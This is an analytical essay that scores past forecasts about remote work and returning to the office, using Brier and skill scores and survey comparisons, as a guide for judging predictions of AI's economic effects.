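# What Forecasts of Remote Work and the End of the Office Teach About Predicting AI's Economic Effects

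## Why judge AI forecasts by old forecasts about offices?

Remote work is paid work that people do away from their employer's premises, usually at home. Until 2020 it was uncommon and growing slowly. The COVID-19 pandemic then moved office work into people's homes within weeks. Economists, executives, property analysts and commentators began to predict, often with great confidence, how many days people would work at home, how much office space companies would give up, what the buildings would be worth and who would leave the big cities. Most of their deadlines have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked. Most forecasts of what artificial intelligence will do to jobs, wages and output can't be checked yet, but they come from much the same kinds of people. The office forecasts also concern a related question, which is how far and how fast a technology changes the way people work.

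The shift to remote work happened quickly. Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Remote Work*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans in the first days of April 2020 and again in early May. About half of those who had held jobs before the pandemic were working from home, and 35.2% had recently switched from commuting. The two waves gave nearly the same answers, so most of the move was over by early April. Vaccines followed in 2021, and employers set dates for a return to the office but often postponed them. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that from mid-2022 people worked from home about as many days as employers planned, and that about 26% of paid workdays in the United States were done at home in July 2026. By then the office market was recovering too. *Top-Quality Space Leads Broadening Office Market Recovery* (2026),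 from the large property firm CBRE, recorded a ninth straight quarter of growth in occupied office space.

Few of the people making predictions in 2020 described that outcome explicitly. Nicoll, in *The office as we knew it is dead*, announced a permanent change. That September, Moran (2020), the head of a property firm's Irish arm, responded to such claims in *Despite COVID-19, the end of the office is far from nigh*, arguing that companies would still need offices for colleagues, culture and collaboration. A month later, Roberts (2020) published *No, offices aren't going away*, whose full headline added that they wouldn't be the same. The articles hardly disagree despite their headlines, and all three writers could claim today to have been right. Nicoll expected fewer people to travel to the office and more of the space to be used for collaborative work, which Moran could have accepted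 without changing much of the argument.

Barclays, the British bank, is a small example of the same difficulty. RTÉ's *Barclays CEO says 'putting 7,000 people in a building may be thing...'* (2020) reported that its chief executive, Jes Staley, told reporters in April 2020 that putting 7,000 people in one building might be over. Fourteen months later Barclays (2021) announced that it would move its investment bank out of a neighbouring block and bring all its staff in Canary Wharf, London's eastern financial district, into a single headquarters. CoStar News' *Barclays Stays Put in Major HQ Commitment to Canary Wharf* (2023) reported that in December 2023 the bank extended its lease there to at least 2039 and paid at least £263 million to end its tenancy at another address on the estate. In June 2026 it bought a 999-year leasehold on the headquarters, which has more than a million square feet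 of workspace. CWG (2026), the estate's developer, valued the deal at £750 million.

We can't say whether Staley was right, because he named no measure and no date. Barclays did give up space, as he implied, but it also gathered its people into one very large building, which is close to the opposite of what he described. Counting how many of them are there on an ordinary Tuesday might give a different answer again.

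### What makes a prediction scorable

A scorable prediction names a quantity, a date and the source that will supply the number. These are its resolution criteria, the terms that settle whether it came true. Ideally the forecaster also gives a probability.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, came close to this standard in May 2020. He expected half of the company's workforce to be working remotely within five to ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's remote working plan could change Silicon Valley forever* (2020). Axios' *Facebook could have 50% of staff on remote work by 2030* quotes him calling this "not a target, just a prediction". The forecast includes a quantity and an outer date but no probability and no source, and the company itself holds the headcount. Zuckerberg also has some power to make the forecast come true, or to drop it. The forecast remains open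 because its outer date is 2030.

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on the source used to check it. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, compares the main American surveys. The Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which Barrero and colleagues run online every month, put the share of workdays at home at 28.7%. The Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey gave 29.1%. The American Time Use Survey gave 19.8%, counting only days with at least six hours of work at home, and the Current Population Survey, which counts hours, gave 14.3%. A 2020 forecast of 20% would therefore be almost exactly right by the Time Use Survey, much too high by the Current Population Survey and much too low by the two online surveys. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found that the surveys differ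 much less when they cover the same people and ask about the same thing, and estimated that about a quarter of paid workdays are worked from home. Decker still thinks that group's estimates tend to be too high. Estimates of office vacancy also differ, though by less. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why empty offices affect more than landlords*, reports CBRE's rate for the second quarter of 2026 as 18.3%, while the *U.S. Office Report* (2026) from CBRE's rival Cushman & Wakefield gives 19.8%.

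Probabilities are rarer still. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, said in a panel discussion that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Staley's "may be" is a phrase of this kind. Tetlock explained that well-known forecasters gain little from giving a number because the "best they can do is tie", and they lose standing if they turn out wrong.

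"The office is dead" gives no number or date. Readers can turn it into several testable claims, but whether the forecast was right depends on which claim they test.

- *By the summer of 2026, most full-time employees in the United States will work at home at least one day a week.* This is wrong. Over the year to August 2026, Barrero and colleagues found 62% of full-time employees on site every day, 26% in hybrid work (some days at home, some at the employer's premises) and 12% fully remote.
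- *Home working will not fall back to its 2019 level by 2026.* This is right, and by a wide margin. Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting increase with almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace.
- *By 2026, people who do go to the office will spend most of those days on work they could have done at home.* This one is close. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, surveyed college-educated Americans and found that they spend roughly half of their office days entirely on video calls or solo work.

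Someone who wrote in 2020 that the office was dead can defend that forecast with good data for the second claim, and a critic can dispute it with good data for the first.

### Scoring a forecast

When forecasters do give probabilities, the first thing to check is calibration, or how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about four in five of the things they call 80% likely will happen. Judging calibration takes many predictions, because a sound 80% forecast can still fail. But calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated but uninformative. Tetlock therefore names a second property, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

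The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, covers both. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

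A skill score compares that result with a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show any skill:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's squared error ÷ baseline's squared error)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Suppose someone had asked two questions in 2020. Will people in the United States do at least a fifth of their paid workdays at home in July 2026, according to the survey by Barrero and colleagues? (They did.) Will most full-time employees work at home at least one day a week? (They don't.) Here are three invented forecasters, scored against a baseline that gives every question a 50% chance of a yes.

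| Forecaster | First question (happened) | Second question (did not) | Mean Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 90% | 0.41 | −0.64 |
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Discriminating | 80% | 30% | 0.065 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The bold forecaster was right about the first question, and would no doubt mention it. Over both, a coin would have done better.

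The same formula works for plain numbers, which is useful because hardly anyone in 2020 attached a probability to their forecast. Suppose, in round figures, that people did 5% of workdays at home before the pandemic and 25% afterwards. The baseline forecast, "everything returns to 2019 levels", is off by 20 points, a squared error of 400. A forecast of 20% is off by 5 points, which gives a squared error of 25 and a skill of 0.94. A forecast of 50% is off by 25 points, which gives a squared error of 625 and a skill of −0.56, so it does worse than the no-change baseline even though it correctly predicted that home working would grow.

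How good a forecast looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. "Everything returns to 2019" was an obvious rule in April 2020, but so was "everything stays as it is this month", which would have left about half of all workers at home. A forecast can beat one and lose to the other. The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new one is. In 2020 a forecaster could have grouped the pandemic with earlier disasters, after which people mostly went back to their old routines, or with the spread of earlier communication technologies, which people seldom gave up once they had them. The disasters suggest full offices and the technologies suggest empty ones, and arithmetic can't settle which class is right. Forecasts about offices are themselves one possible reference class for forecasts about AI, and it is just as unclear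 whether they are the right one.

### Direction, size and timing

We can learn much more from a forecast like the 50% one above by separately grading its direction (which way), size (how much) and timing (by when) than by judging the whole forecast true or false. Each of the three can be right, close, wrong or unresolved.

A forecast's direction is right if the measure moved the way the forecaster expected, and close if reasonable measures disagree. Its size is right if the outcome falls inside the forecaster's range or within about a tenth of the stated figure, close if it falls within about a quarter, and wrong beyond that. Its timing is right if the change came within the stated period, and close if it missed by less than half the length of that period. Size is unresolved if the forecaster gave no figure, and timing is unresolved if the forecaster gave no date or the deadline hasn't passed.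 These cut-offs are arbitrary, and other reasonable ones would move some predictions between right and close, but applying the same cut-offs to every forecaster matters more than which ones are used.

On these terms Staley's remark is at best close on direction. It is unresolved on size and timing.

### Choosing predictions after the outcome is known

Applying all of this correctly can still give a false result if the outcome decides which predictions are scored. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each scattered at random around an average that varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the average each time and predicted it. Another always predicted zero. A third, the "extremist", knew the average but added 2.5 to it, a large exaggeration when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over all the cases,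 the mean squared errors were 0.67 for the informed forecaster, 0.99 for the one who always predicted zero and 6.96 for the extremist. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were scored, the informed forecaster's error rose to 2.12 and the extremist's fell to 1.61, the lowest of the three.

The extremist hadn't learned anything, but constant exaggeration goes unpenalised when the sample excludes every case that would have exposed it. Lerch and colleagues point to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the press credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight and rarely asked what else they had predicted. Specialists still make this mistake. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), some recent comparisons of AI weather models score only the forecasts for times when an extreme event occurred, which favours models that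 predict extremes too often.

Forecasters of the office's future can look wise or foolish depending on which outcome we start from. If we start with the buildings that lost most of their value, we can find people who predicted it. If we start with a busy office tower in 2026, we can find people who wrongly predicted the end of the office, and they may be the same people. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then averaging what happened to each group. For offices, that means collecting, for example, every dated prediction of a large fall in demand, including forgotten ones, before counting how many came true.

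That remedy can only be partial here. Anyone choosing predictions in 2026 already knows how things turned out, and the 2020 predictions that are easiest to find are the ones people kept quoting because they came true or failed badly. Tetlock's complaint that experts have little power to predict but great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards also applies to people who grade forecasts. And since all these predictions concern one pandemic, twenty that came true together are much weaker evidence of skill than twenty successes on unrelated events. One can still choose predictions by features that were visible at the time (who made them, when, and with what number), include forecasters from both camps, and keep the predictions whose grades are inconvenient for one's argument.

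## How close were the forecasts of working from home?

The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis made the easiest forecast to check. In October 2020 they predicted that Americans would do 20% of their full workdays at home after the pandemic, compared with 5% before it. They took the figure from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which they had started that May and still run. The survey is also the main record of how much Americans have worked from home since then.

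The survey is an online questionnaire. Commercial firms recruit respondents from panels of people who answer surveys for airline miles, cash or online game credits, and nobody signs up for this survey in particular. At first it covered US residents aged 20 to 64 who had earned at least $20,000 in 2019. The economists dropped people who finished implausibly fast, about a fifth of the sample, and weighted the rest to match official population figures. They acknowledged that people who answer online surveys might also be more likely to work from home, and that weighting couldn't rule this out.

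The economists based their forecast on one question. They asked workers how many full days a week their employer was planning for them to work at home "after COVID, in 2022 and later". Each planned day counted as 20% of the week, while "never" and "about once or twice per month" counted as zero. The economists also entered a zero for workers whose employer hadn't raised the matter, because they thought employers seldom discuss home working with people whose jobs don't allow it. They left out anyone without an employer. The forecast is the average of the answers. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. About half of employees could work from home, and the typical plan for them was two days a week, or 40% of the week, which works out to 20% across all employees.

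The headline forecast changed slightly between drafts. The October slides for *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2020), based on 12,500 responses, gave 20% in the abstract, 23.1% for the average employer plan on a later slide, and 20 to 25% in the conclusion. Another draft, with 15,000 responses, gave 22%. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) also forecast 22% in January 2021, from 22,500 responses. The April 2021 version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) gave 20%, but its estimate was 21.3% across all survey waves and 22.2% in the latest wave, so the lower figure looks more like rounding than a revised forecast.

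### The forecast against its own survey

WFH Research (2025), the economists' own project, put the share of paid days worked at home at about 27% in September 2025, and WFH Research (2026) put it at about 25% in January 2026. In Barrero, Bloom and Davis's monthly series, *Work from Home Rate* (2026), the share ranged from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026. The July 2026 figure was about 26%.

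With 20% as the forecast, 26% as the outcome and 5% as the baseline ("everything returns to 2019 levels"), the skill score is

skill = 1 − (20 − 26)² ÷ (5 − 26)² = 1 − 36 ÷ 441 = 0.92

The January forecast of 22% would score 0.96. The April forecast also beats the opposite baseline, in which Americans would keep doing about 45% of their paid work at home, as they did in March 2021. Against that baseline, it scores 0.90.

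These scores are very high, partly because both baselines were so far off. The cut-offs for size are stricter. A forecast of 20% counts as close only if the outcome is no higher than about 25%, so the January 2026 reading passes and the July reading just fails. "Close" seems fair for a series that moves two or three points from month to month. The economists gave a standard error of 0.2 points for their 21.3%, but this covers only sampling noise in the answers, and the miss was more than twenty times as large.

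The forecast was right about the direction and the timing, but it gave the timing only as "in 2022 and later," so whoever checks it can choose the year. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) reports a share of 28% in June 2023, which makes the miss eight points instead of six. The miss may still shrink. Barrero and colleagues describe home working as stabilizing since about 2023, but their table shows that people with four-year degrees worked from home on 37.2% of workdays in 2022, 33.2% in 2025 and 30.8% in the first part of 2026.

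Some of the six points comes from a change in the sample. The forecast left out people without an employer, whereas the survey's headline outcome includes the self-employed and contractors, who work from home more than employees do. The October 2020 slides break down employers' plans by education, and the September 2026 update does the same for how much full-time employees actually work from home, so we can compare the two.

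| Education | Employers' plans, October 2020 | Full-time employees, year to August 2026 | All workers, 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 15.4% | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| One to three years of college | 20.0% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Four-year degree | 25.6% | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 31.4% | 31.4% | 32.7% |

(The 2020 figure in the top row covers only people who finished high school.)

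For employees, three of the four plans came within about a percentage point, and only the plan for people with four-year degrees was clearly too low. The match is partly luck, because the same comparison would have looked much worse in 2022, when all workers with graduate degrees did 39.5% of their days at home. The economists have also lowered the earnings threshold and changed the weights since 2020. Even so, employers' plans seem to have predicted what their own employees would do better than the headline miss suggests.

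### Why the verdict depends on the measure

Barrero, Bloom and Davis made the forecast and also produce the data series that makes it look too low. Both come from the same kind of online panel. If people who work from home are more likely to join such panels, the forecast and the measured outcome are both too high, and agreement between them is weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate. Measures from other sources are a better test of the level of working from home, and differences in their survey questions help explain why their results differ.

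In the American Time Use Survey, people account for a single day, activity by activity. Its 19.8% estimate depends on the six-hour threshold. Buckman and colleagues found that the share rises to 21.6% with a four-hour threshold and 25.2% with a two-hour threshold. The sample of 1,671 people was small and excluded the self-employed. When Buckman and colleagues also excluded the self-employed and contractors from the online survey, the gap between the two surveys' estimates fell by almost half.

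The 14.3% from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labor force, is the share of hours worked at home "for pay". HR Brew (2023) reported that the survey at first counted only people who were working remotely because of the pandemic. From October 2022 the question was broader, but it still opened by mentioning COVID-19, and Buckman and colleagues suspected that this led people to leave out work at home they no longer connected with the pandemic. In October 2023 they gave the official wording to a quarter of their own respondents and a reworded version to another quarter. The reworded version dropped the mention of the pandemic and the words "for pay", and it included work in coffee shops and friends' homes. It raised the share of hours by three percentage points, far too little to account for the whole difference.

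The best-known figure from the Current Population Survey is the share of workers who do any work at home. Chinander (2026), in *Is remote work declining?*, put it at nearly 22% for 2025. Its match with the January 2021 forecast of 22% is a coincidence, because the forecast was for the share of days worked at home, not the share of workers. Remote workers in the survey averaged about 26 hours a week at home. In a 40-hour week, 22% of workers doing 26 hours each comes to about 14% of all hours, which is where the survey's lower figure comes from.

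Small differences in wording matter in the online surveys too. The Household Pulse Survey's 29.1%, one of the highest estimates, comes from a question about whether anyone in the household worked from home. A question in the same survey about whether the respondent did so gave 24.9%.

Employers give lower figures than workers. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View of Work*, used the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers more than 150,000 American firms. They found that between November 2024 and January 2025 employees worked from home one day a week on average, or 20% of a five-day week. But 75% of the firms don't track how much their employees work from home, so many of the answers must be estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's smaller poll of senior managers, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, also produced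 a figure of 20% in November 2024. Buckman and colleagues then looked at the people in their own survey who most resembled those firms' staff, full-time employees of companies at least five years old, and got 22%.

| Measure | Share at home | Forecast of 20% | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household Pulse Survey, household question, 2023 | 29.1% of days | 9.1 points too low | Wrong |
| Barrero and colleagues, July 2026 | 26% of days | 6 points too low | Just misses close |
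| Household Pulse Survey, own work, 2023 | 24.9% of days | 4.9 points too low | Close |
| Barrero and colleagues, employees of established firms, November 2024 | 22% of days | 2 points too low | Right |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2024 | 20% of days | Exact | Right |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, winter 2024–25 | One day a week | Exact | Right |
| American Time Use Survey, 2023 | 19.8% of days | 0.2 points too high | Right |
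| Current Population Survey, 2023 | 14.3% of hours | 5.7 points too high | Just misses close |

The forecast was too low compared with online surveys of workers, nearly exact compared with time diaries and data from employers, and too high compared with the Current Population Survey. The middle rows of the table probably deserve the most weight, because they come closest to measuring the forecast's subject, full days worked by people with employers. The question isn't settled, though, since Decker argues that random error can't explain the gaps between the surveys.

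People arguing about remote work also often cite data from Kastle, a security company that counts people swiping into office buildings, and Placer.ai, which tracks mobile phones in them. Both cover only office buildings, so neither can show whether a forecast about the whole workforce was right. None of these measures captures the remote work of people who travel to an office and then spend the day on video calls. Emanuel and Harrington estimate that measures confined to home working miss up to three quarters of remote work. This gap doesn't affect forecasts of days worked at home, but it would matter a great deal for forecasts of how much colleagues would see of one another.

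### The moving starting point

The 5% baseline has changed as well. In January 2021 Barrero and colleagues calculated it from a part of the Time Use Survey that covered about 10,000 wage and salary workers in 2017 and 2018. Only 14.7% of them ever worked full days at home. Weighting those people by how often they did so gave 5.3% of all workdays. (The printed formula uses 17.4% for the group at home three or four days a week, where the list above it has 12.8%. With the listed figure the answer is 4.8%, so little depends on it.)

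The larger problem is that the sample left out the self-employed, who often work at home. HR Brew reported that this may have made the pre-pandemic figure about three points too low. By 2023, Barrero, Bloom and Davis were describing 28% as four times the 2019 share, which implies a 2019 share of 7%. In the current version of the working paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that people worked from home on about 25% of paid workdays as of 2025, 3.5 times the 2019 level, which also implies about 7%. But in *The Future of Working from Home*, Bloom (2024) still called 25% a fivefold increase, which implies the older figure of about 5%.

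Moving the baseline from 5% to 7% lowers the skill score only from 0.92 to 0.90, but it can make a forecast that was too low look too high. In April 2021 the economists also stated their forecast as four times the pre-pandemic level. By their revised figures the multiple is 3.5, so the forecast was slightly too high as a multiple, even though it was too low as a share of workdays.

The original forecast is also getting harder to find. The working paper has kept its title and number, but its abstract now gives the outcome for 2025 instead of the forecast. A reader today could easily conclude that 25% was the original forecast.

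Evidence from other countries suggests that a lasting rise in home working wasn't peculiar to the United States, although it can't be used to judge the accuracy of an American forecast. Barrero, Bloom and Davis noted in April 2021 that a similar British survey had found much the same patterns. The Global Survey of Working Arrangements later covered full-time workers in 27 countries. Buckman and colleagues cite its findings that home working saved each worker about two hours of commuting a week in 2021 and 2022, and that workers valued the option at 5% of their pay on average. In the United States, workers valued two or three days a week at home at about 8%. SQ Magazine mentions a more recent global study in *PNAS*, which found that home working among college-educated employees has been stable since 2022. Stability is an important part of the American economists' prediction, but it doesn't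 show whether they predicted the right level.

### Executives and employees

Executives had answered much the same question in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. In May 2020 their firms expected people to do 18% of full workdays at home after the pandemic, and in February 2021 they expected 15%. The same survey found 20% in November 2024, so we can compare the forecasts with executives' own later answers, which avoids most of the problems of definition. The first forecast was right or very nearly right. The second was wrong by the cut-offs used here, although the executives who made it had nine more months of experience.

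Employees' wishes would have been a much worse guide than employers' plans. In October 2020 workers said they would like to spend about 44% of their workdays at home. The outcome was 26%, so a forecast based on their wishes would have been right about the direction but 18 points too high, with a skill of 0.27. Anyone in 2020 who reasoned that companies would have to give workers what they wanted would have made roughly this mistake.

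### Upwork's hiring managers

Ozimek (2020), the chief economist of Upwork, published a survey in *Economist Report* of more than 1,000 American hiring managers, conducted in late October and early November 2020. The managers expected 26.7% of workers to be fully remote in a year and 22.9% in five years, up from 12.3% before the pandemic. Ozimek calculated that the five-year figure meant 36.2 million fully remote workers by 2025. Upwork had a commercial interest in the results because it runs an online marketplace for freelancers, most of whom work remotely.

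That date has passed. In the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, about half the predicted share, so the forecast got the size wrong. Some other surveys come closer to the forecast. For 2023, Buckman and colleagues found 10.0% in the Current Population Survey, 13.9% in the American Community Survey, 16.9% in their own data and 20.2% in the Household Pulse Survey. Only the last would make the forecast close, and it again relies on the question about households. The one-year forecast was no more accurate. Chinander cites an analysis of census data in which almost 18% of workers were fully remote in 2021.

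The same analysis put the 2019 share at 6%, about half the managers' figure of 12.3%. A forecast of a complete return to that census figure would have been six points off. The managers were nearly eleven points off, which gives them a skill of −2.3. But if Upwork's survey tends to find about twice as much fully remote work as the census does, it may be fairer to judge the expected increase than the level. The managers expected a rise of 10.6 points, which is close to the rise of about eight points from 6% in 2019 to 13.9% in the 2023 American Community Survey.

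Ozimek's report also contains a more accurate forecast, which Upwork publicized much less. Ozimek expected just over one third of workers to work remotely at least some of the time in the long run. The survey by Barrero and colleagues now finds that 38% of full-time employees do this, so the forecast was about right. The managers overestimated how many of these people would work from home all week.

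Upwork (2020) made things worse in its press release, with the headline that 22% of the American workforce "will be remote by 2025". The headline presented what managers expected as what would happen, dropped the word "fully", and cut 22.9 to 22. The survey's stated margin of error, about three points, could only add to the impression of precision. It measures how well the 1,000 managers represent all hiring managers, not whether hiring managers can predict the future.

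Upwork asked hiring managers several times how much they expected full-time remote work to grow over five years. Their forecast rose from 30% in late 2019 to 65% early in the pandemic and 87% by November 2020. Upwork's *Future Workforce Report 2021* (2021) raised the share expected to be fully remote from 22.9% to nearly 28%. Each revision took the forecast further from the outcome. The managers' best forecast was probably the one they made before the pandemic, since 30% growth on a base of 12.3% would have meant about 16% fully remote.

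### McKinsey and Facebook

In February 2021 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, wrote that 20 to 25% of workers in advanced economies could work from home three to five days a week. This was an estimate of how many people were able to work that way, not a forecast of how many would. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had made a similar feasibility estimate for American jobs in 2020. Any amount of home working up to McKinsey's figure, including none, is consistent with the estimate.

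McKinsey's range may turn out to match the actual share. In the United States, 12% of full-time employees are fully remote and another 26% are hybrid, so the share working from home three or more days a week is between 12% and 38%. McKinsey would deserve little credit for a match, because it didn't predict one. The direction, size and timing are all unresolved.

Even the share of people who could work from home is hard to estimate. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 36.9% of wage and salary workers for 2024–25, but Barrero and colleagues find that 38% of full-time employees actually do work from home. The two groups differ, but an estimate of how many people could work from home isn't much use for checking a forecast if it is lower than the share who already do.

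Mark Zuckerberg's forecast of a half-remote Facebook is also unresolved, although its five-year mark passed in May 2025. Recent news suggests a move in the other direction. Chinander reports that Instagram, which is owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, has begun requiring many of its employees to return to the office full time. Instagram is only one part of Meta, and we can't infer from this rule how many people at the company work remotely. But the rule does show why it is odd to score an executive's forecast about their own firm, since the result will reflect Meta's policy more than anyone's foresight.

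## Did the full return to the office that executives predicted happen?

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys chief executives of large companies every year. In 2023, 64% of them predicted a full return to the office by 2026 (KPMG, 2023). *Most bosses think you'll be back in the office* (Royle, 2023) gave the deadline as the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

Between 15 August and 15 September 2023, KPMG surveyed 1,325 chief executives in 11 countries. Their companies all had revenues above $500 million, and a third had revenues above $10 billion. *CEOs want employees back in the office* (Confino, 2023) reports that 62% of the 400 Americans surveyed thought roles based in the office before the pandemic would return there within three years, while only 4% thought they would become fully remote. Because these executives had a great deal of power over the outcome, their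 prediction is an unusually good test of whether such power makes forecasts more accurate.

### The changing answers

KPMG has asked about the office repeatedly, and the answers have swung widely.

| Survey | Americans expecting a full return | All countries | What KPMG asked about, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | 65% | The "ideal" working environment (all countries) |
| August–September 2023 | 62% | 64% | Office roles within three years |
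| Early 2024, US only | About a third | – | A full return within three years |
| July–August 2024 | 79% | 83% | Roles "traditionally based in-office", within three years |
| August–September 2025 | 35% | At most 34% | Corporate employees in three years, with hybrid work split by number of days |

*Defeated CEOs are now conceding hybrid working is here to stay* (Royle, 2024) reported in April 2024 that executives had given up on a full return. Five months later, *Majority of CEOs Think Offices Will Be Filled Again* (Bramwell, 2024) reported that the share expecting one had jumped from 34% to 79%. The three low American readings are almost identical, and the two high ones were taken between them.

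Chance can't explain the 45-point jump from 34% to 79%. KPMG's shorter "pulse" survey had only 100 respondents in its 2026 edition, but even if the 2024 one was that small, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, assuming both samples were random. KPMG also hardly changed the design of its main survey, keeping the same revenue threshold and sampling about 400 Americans each time.

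Changes in the question probably explain some of it. UNLEASH's *KPMG* (2023) describes the 2022 figure for all countries as the share of executives whose ideal was the office, which is a preference rather than a forecast. That figure barely changed between 2022 and 2023, while the American one almost doubled. If KPMG simply pooled its respondents, the share outside the United States must have fallen from about 79% to about 65% in the same year. A single event seems unlikely to have pushed executives in opposite directions, so the two questions were probably different.

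The early 2024 survey looks odd too. About a third of the executives expected a full return and nearly half expected hybrid work, so around a fifth gave some other answer. In the main surveys before and after it, only 4% did.

The change in answer options is easier to see in 2025. In 2024 executives could choose between office, hybrid and remote, and SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, reported that 17% of the American executives chose hybrid. KPMG's *CEO Outlook* (2025) split hybrid into several options, and 51% of the American executives expected three days in the office, 7% four days and 4% two. Nobody expected a fully remote workforce. People tend to spread their answers across the options they see, so splitting one option into several usually attracts more answers to it. An executive who wanted people in the office "most of the time" had to choose between "office"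 and "hybrid" in 2024, but could choose four days in 2025.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Australia's share fell from 82% to 22% in the same year, according to Dynamic Business. Some executives must have changed their minds, or never had firm opinions. Age made only a modest difference. WICPA's *Survey* (2024) reported that 87% of chief executives in their sixties predicted a full return, compared with 75% of those in their forties. Amazon's five-day order didn't cause the 2024 jump either, because the company announced it in September, after KPMG had finished its interviews.

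KPMG's own leaders doubted the percentages. Paul Knopp, then head of the American firm, told Confino that the 62% wasn't "a reliable predictor of what we might look like in three years". Jon Holt, who ran the British firm, expected some form of hybrid work to last. Both were closer to the outcome than most of the executives KPMG had surveyed, though neither gave a number.

The question has since lost prominence. KPMG (2026) reported nothing about office attendance in its pulse survey. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the main 2026 survey of American executives but focused on its findings about cybersecurity, AI and hiring. When asked about apparently conflicting answers on staffing, Knopp's successor, Tim Walsh, said, "You've got to discount the percentages," but agreed with their direction. It would also have been wise to discount the percentages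 in the 2023 forecasts of a full return to the office.

### Where office staff work now

The executives were predicting what would happen to office jobs, so it would be unfair to test their predictions against the whole workforce, which includes shop assistants and bus drivers. The split reported earlier for full-time employees (62% on site, 26% hybrid and 12% remote) makes the return look more complete than it is, because many of the people on site never stopped working there.

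Graduates are a better, though imperfect, proxy for office staff. Barrero and colleagues find that about half of full-time employees with a four-year or graduate degree work from home at least one day a week. The other half includes many nurses and teachers, so the share among graduates with desk jobs is probably higher. Hybrid and remote work are most common in information, finance and insurance, and professional and business services, the industries that occupy office towers.

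The executives were right that home working would fall. Among people with four-year degrees, it fell from 34.8% of full paid workdays in 2023 to 30.8% in the first part of 2026. Among those with graduate degrees, it fell from 36.0% to 32.7%. A full return to the office, five days a week, would have taken both figures to roughly zero, so the actual declines were about a tenth of what executives predicted.

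The size was badly wrong. Treating the majority's view as a forecast of zero home days for people with four-year degrees, and using "nothing changes after 2023" as the baseline, gives

skill = 1 − (0 − 30.8)² ÷ (34.8 − 30.8)² = 1 − 949 ÷ 16 = −58

The score is so low partly because the baseline was very good. It also ignores the minority of executives who expected hybrid work. Another approach is to treat the 62% as if it were a probability. The event didn't happen, so the Brier score is 0.62², or 0.38, which is still worse than the 0.25 for a coin. (A share of people who expect something isn't really a probability, since each of them might be only slightly confident.)

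The predicted timing is now unlikely to be right. The 2024 predictions run to 2027, so almost the whole change would have to happen within about a year. Under the cut-offs used here, the timing could still count as close if the full return came by the middle of 2028.

Data on large companies also suggest that the full return did not happen. *Despite return-to-office-crackdowns, remote work is alive and well* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Kyle de Bruin of Leesman, a workplace research firm, who said that about 3% of the 100 to 130 large companies the firm surveys are in the office five days a week. Companies that hire a firm to study their workplaces may be unusually interested in flexible arrangements, so 3% could well be too low. But the true share would have to be many times higher for the executives' forecast to be right.

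Some people think the full return has happened. An expert quoted in Mortgage Professional's *The return to office is complete* (September 2026) called work from home "essentially done". That is hard to reconcile with about half of graduates working at home every week, unless the expert meant only that the debate is over.

### What the mandates changed

Many executives did what they said they would. Amazon ordered nearly all its corporate staff back for five days a week from January 2025. That same month, President Trump told federal agencies to end remote work and bring employees back full time. De Bruin described JPMorgan and other big banks as fully back. Instagram issued its own return order in 2026.

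Outsiders can't easily see how each order changed attendance, but we can work out roughly how much these orders could have changed the national figures. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees worldwide, and the United States has about 160 million workers. If all of those Amazon employees had been American and had gone from two days a week at home to none, the national share of workdays at home would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same calculation for the federal government's 2.3 million or so civilian employees gives just under 0.6 points, and the real effect must have been smaller because many of them, such as prison guards and airport screeners, could never work at home.

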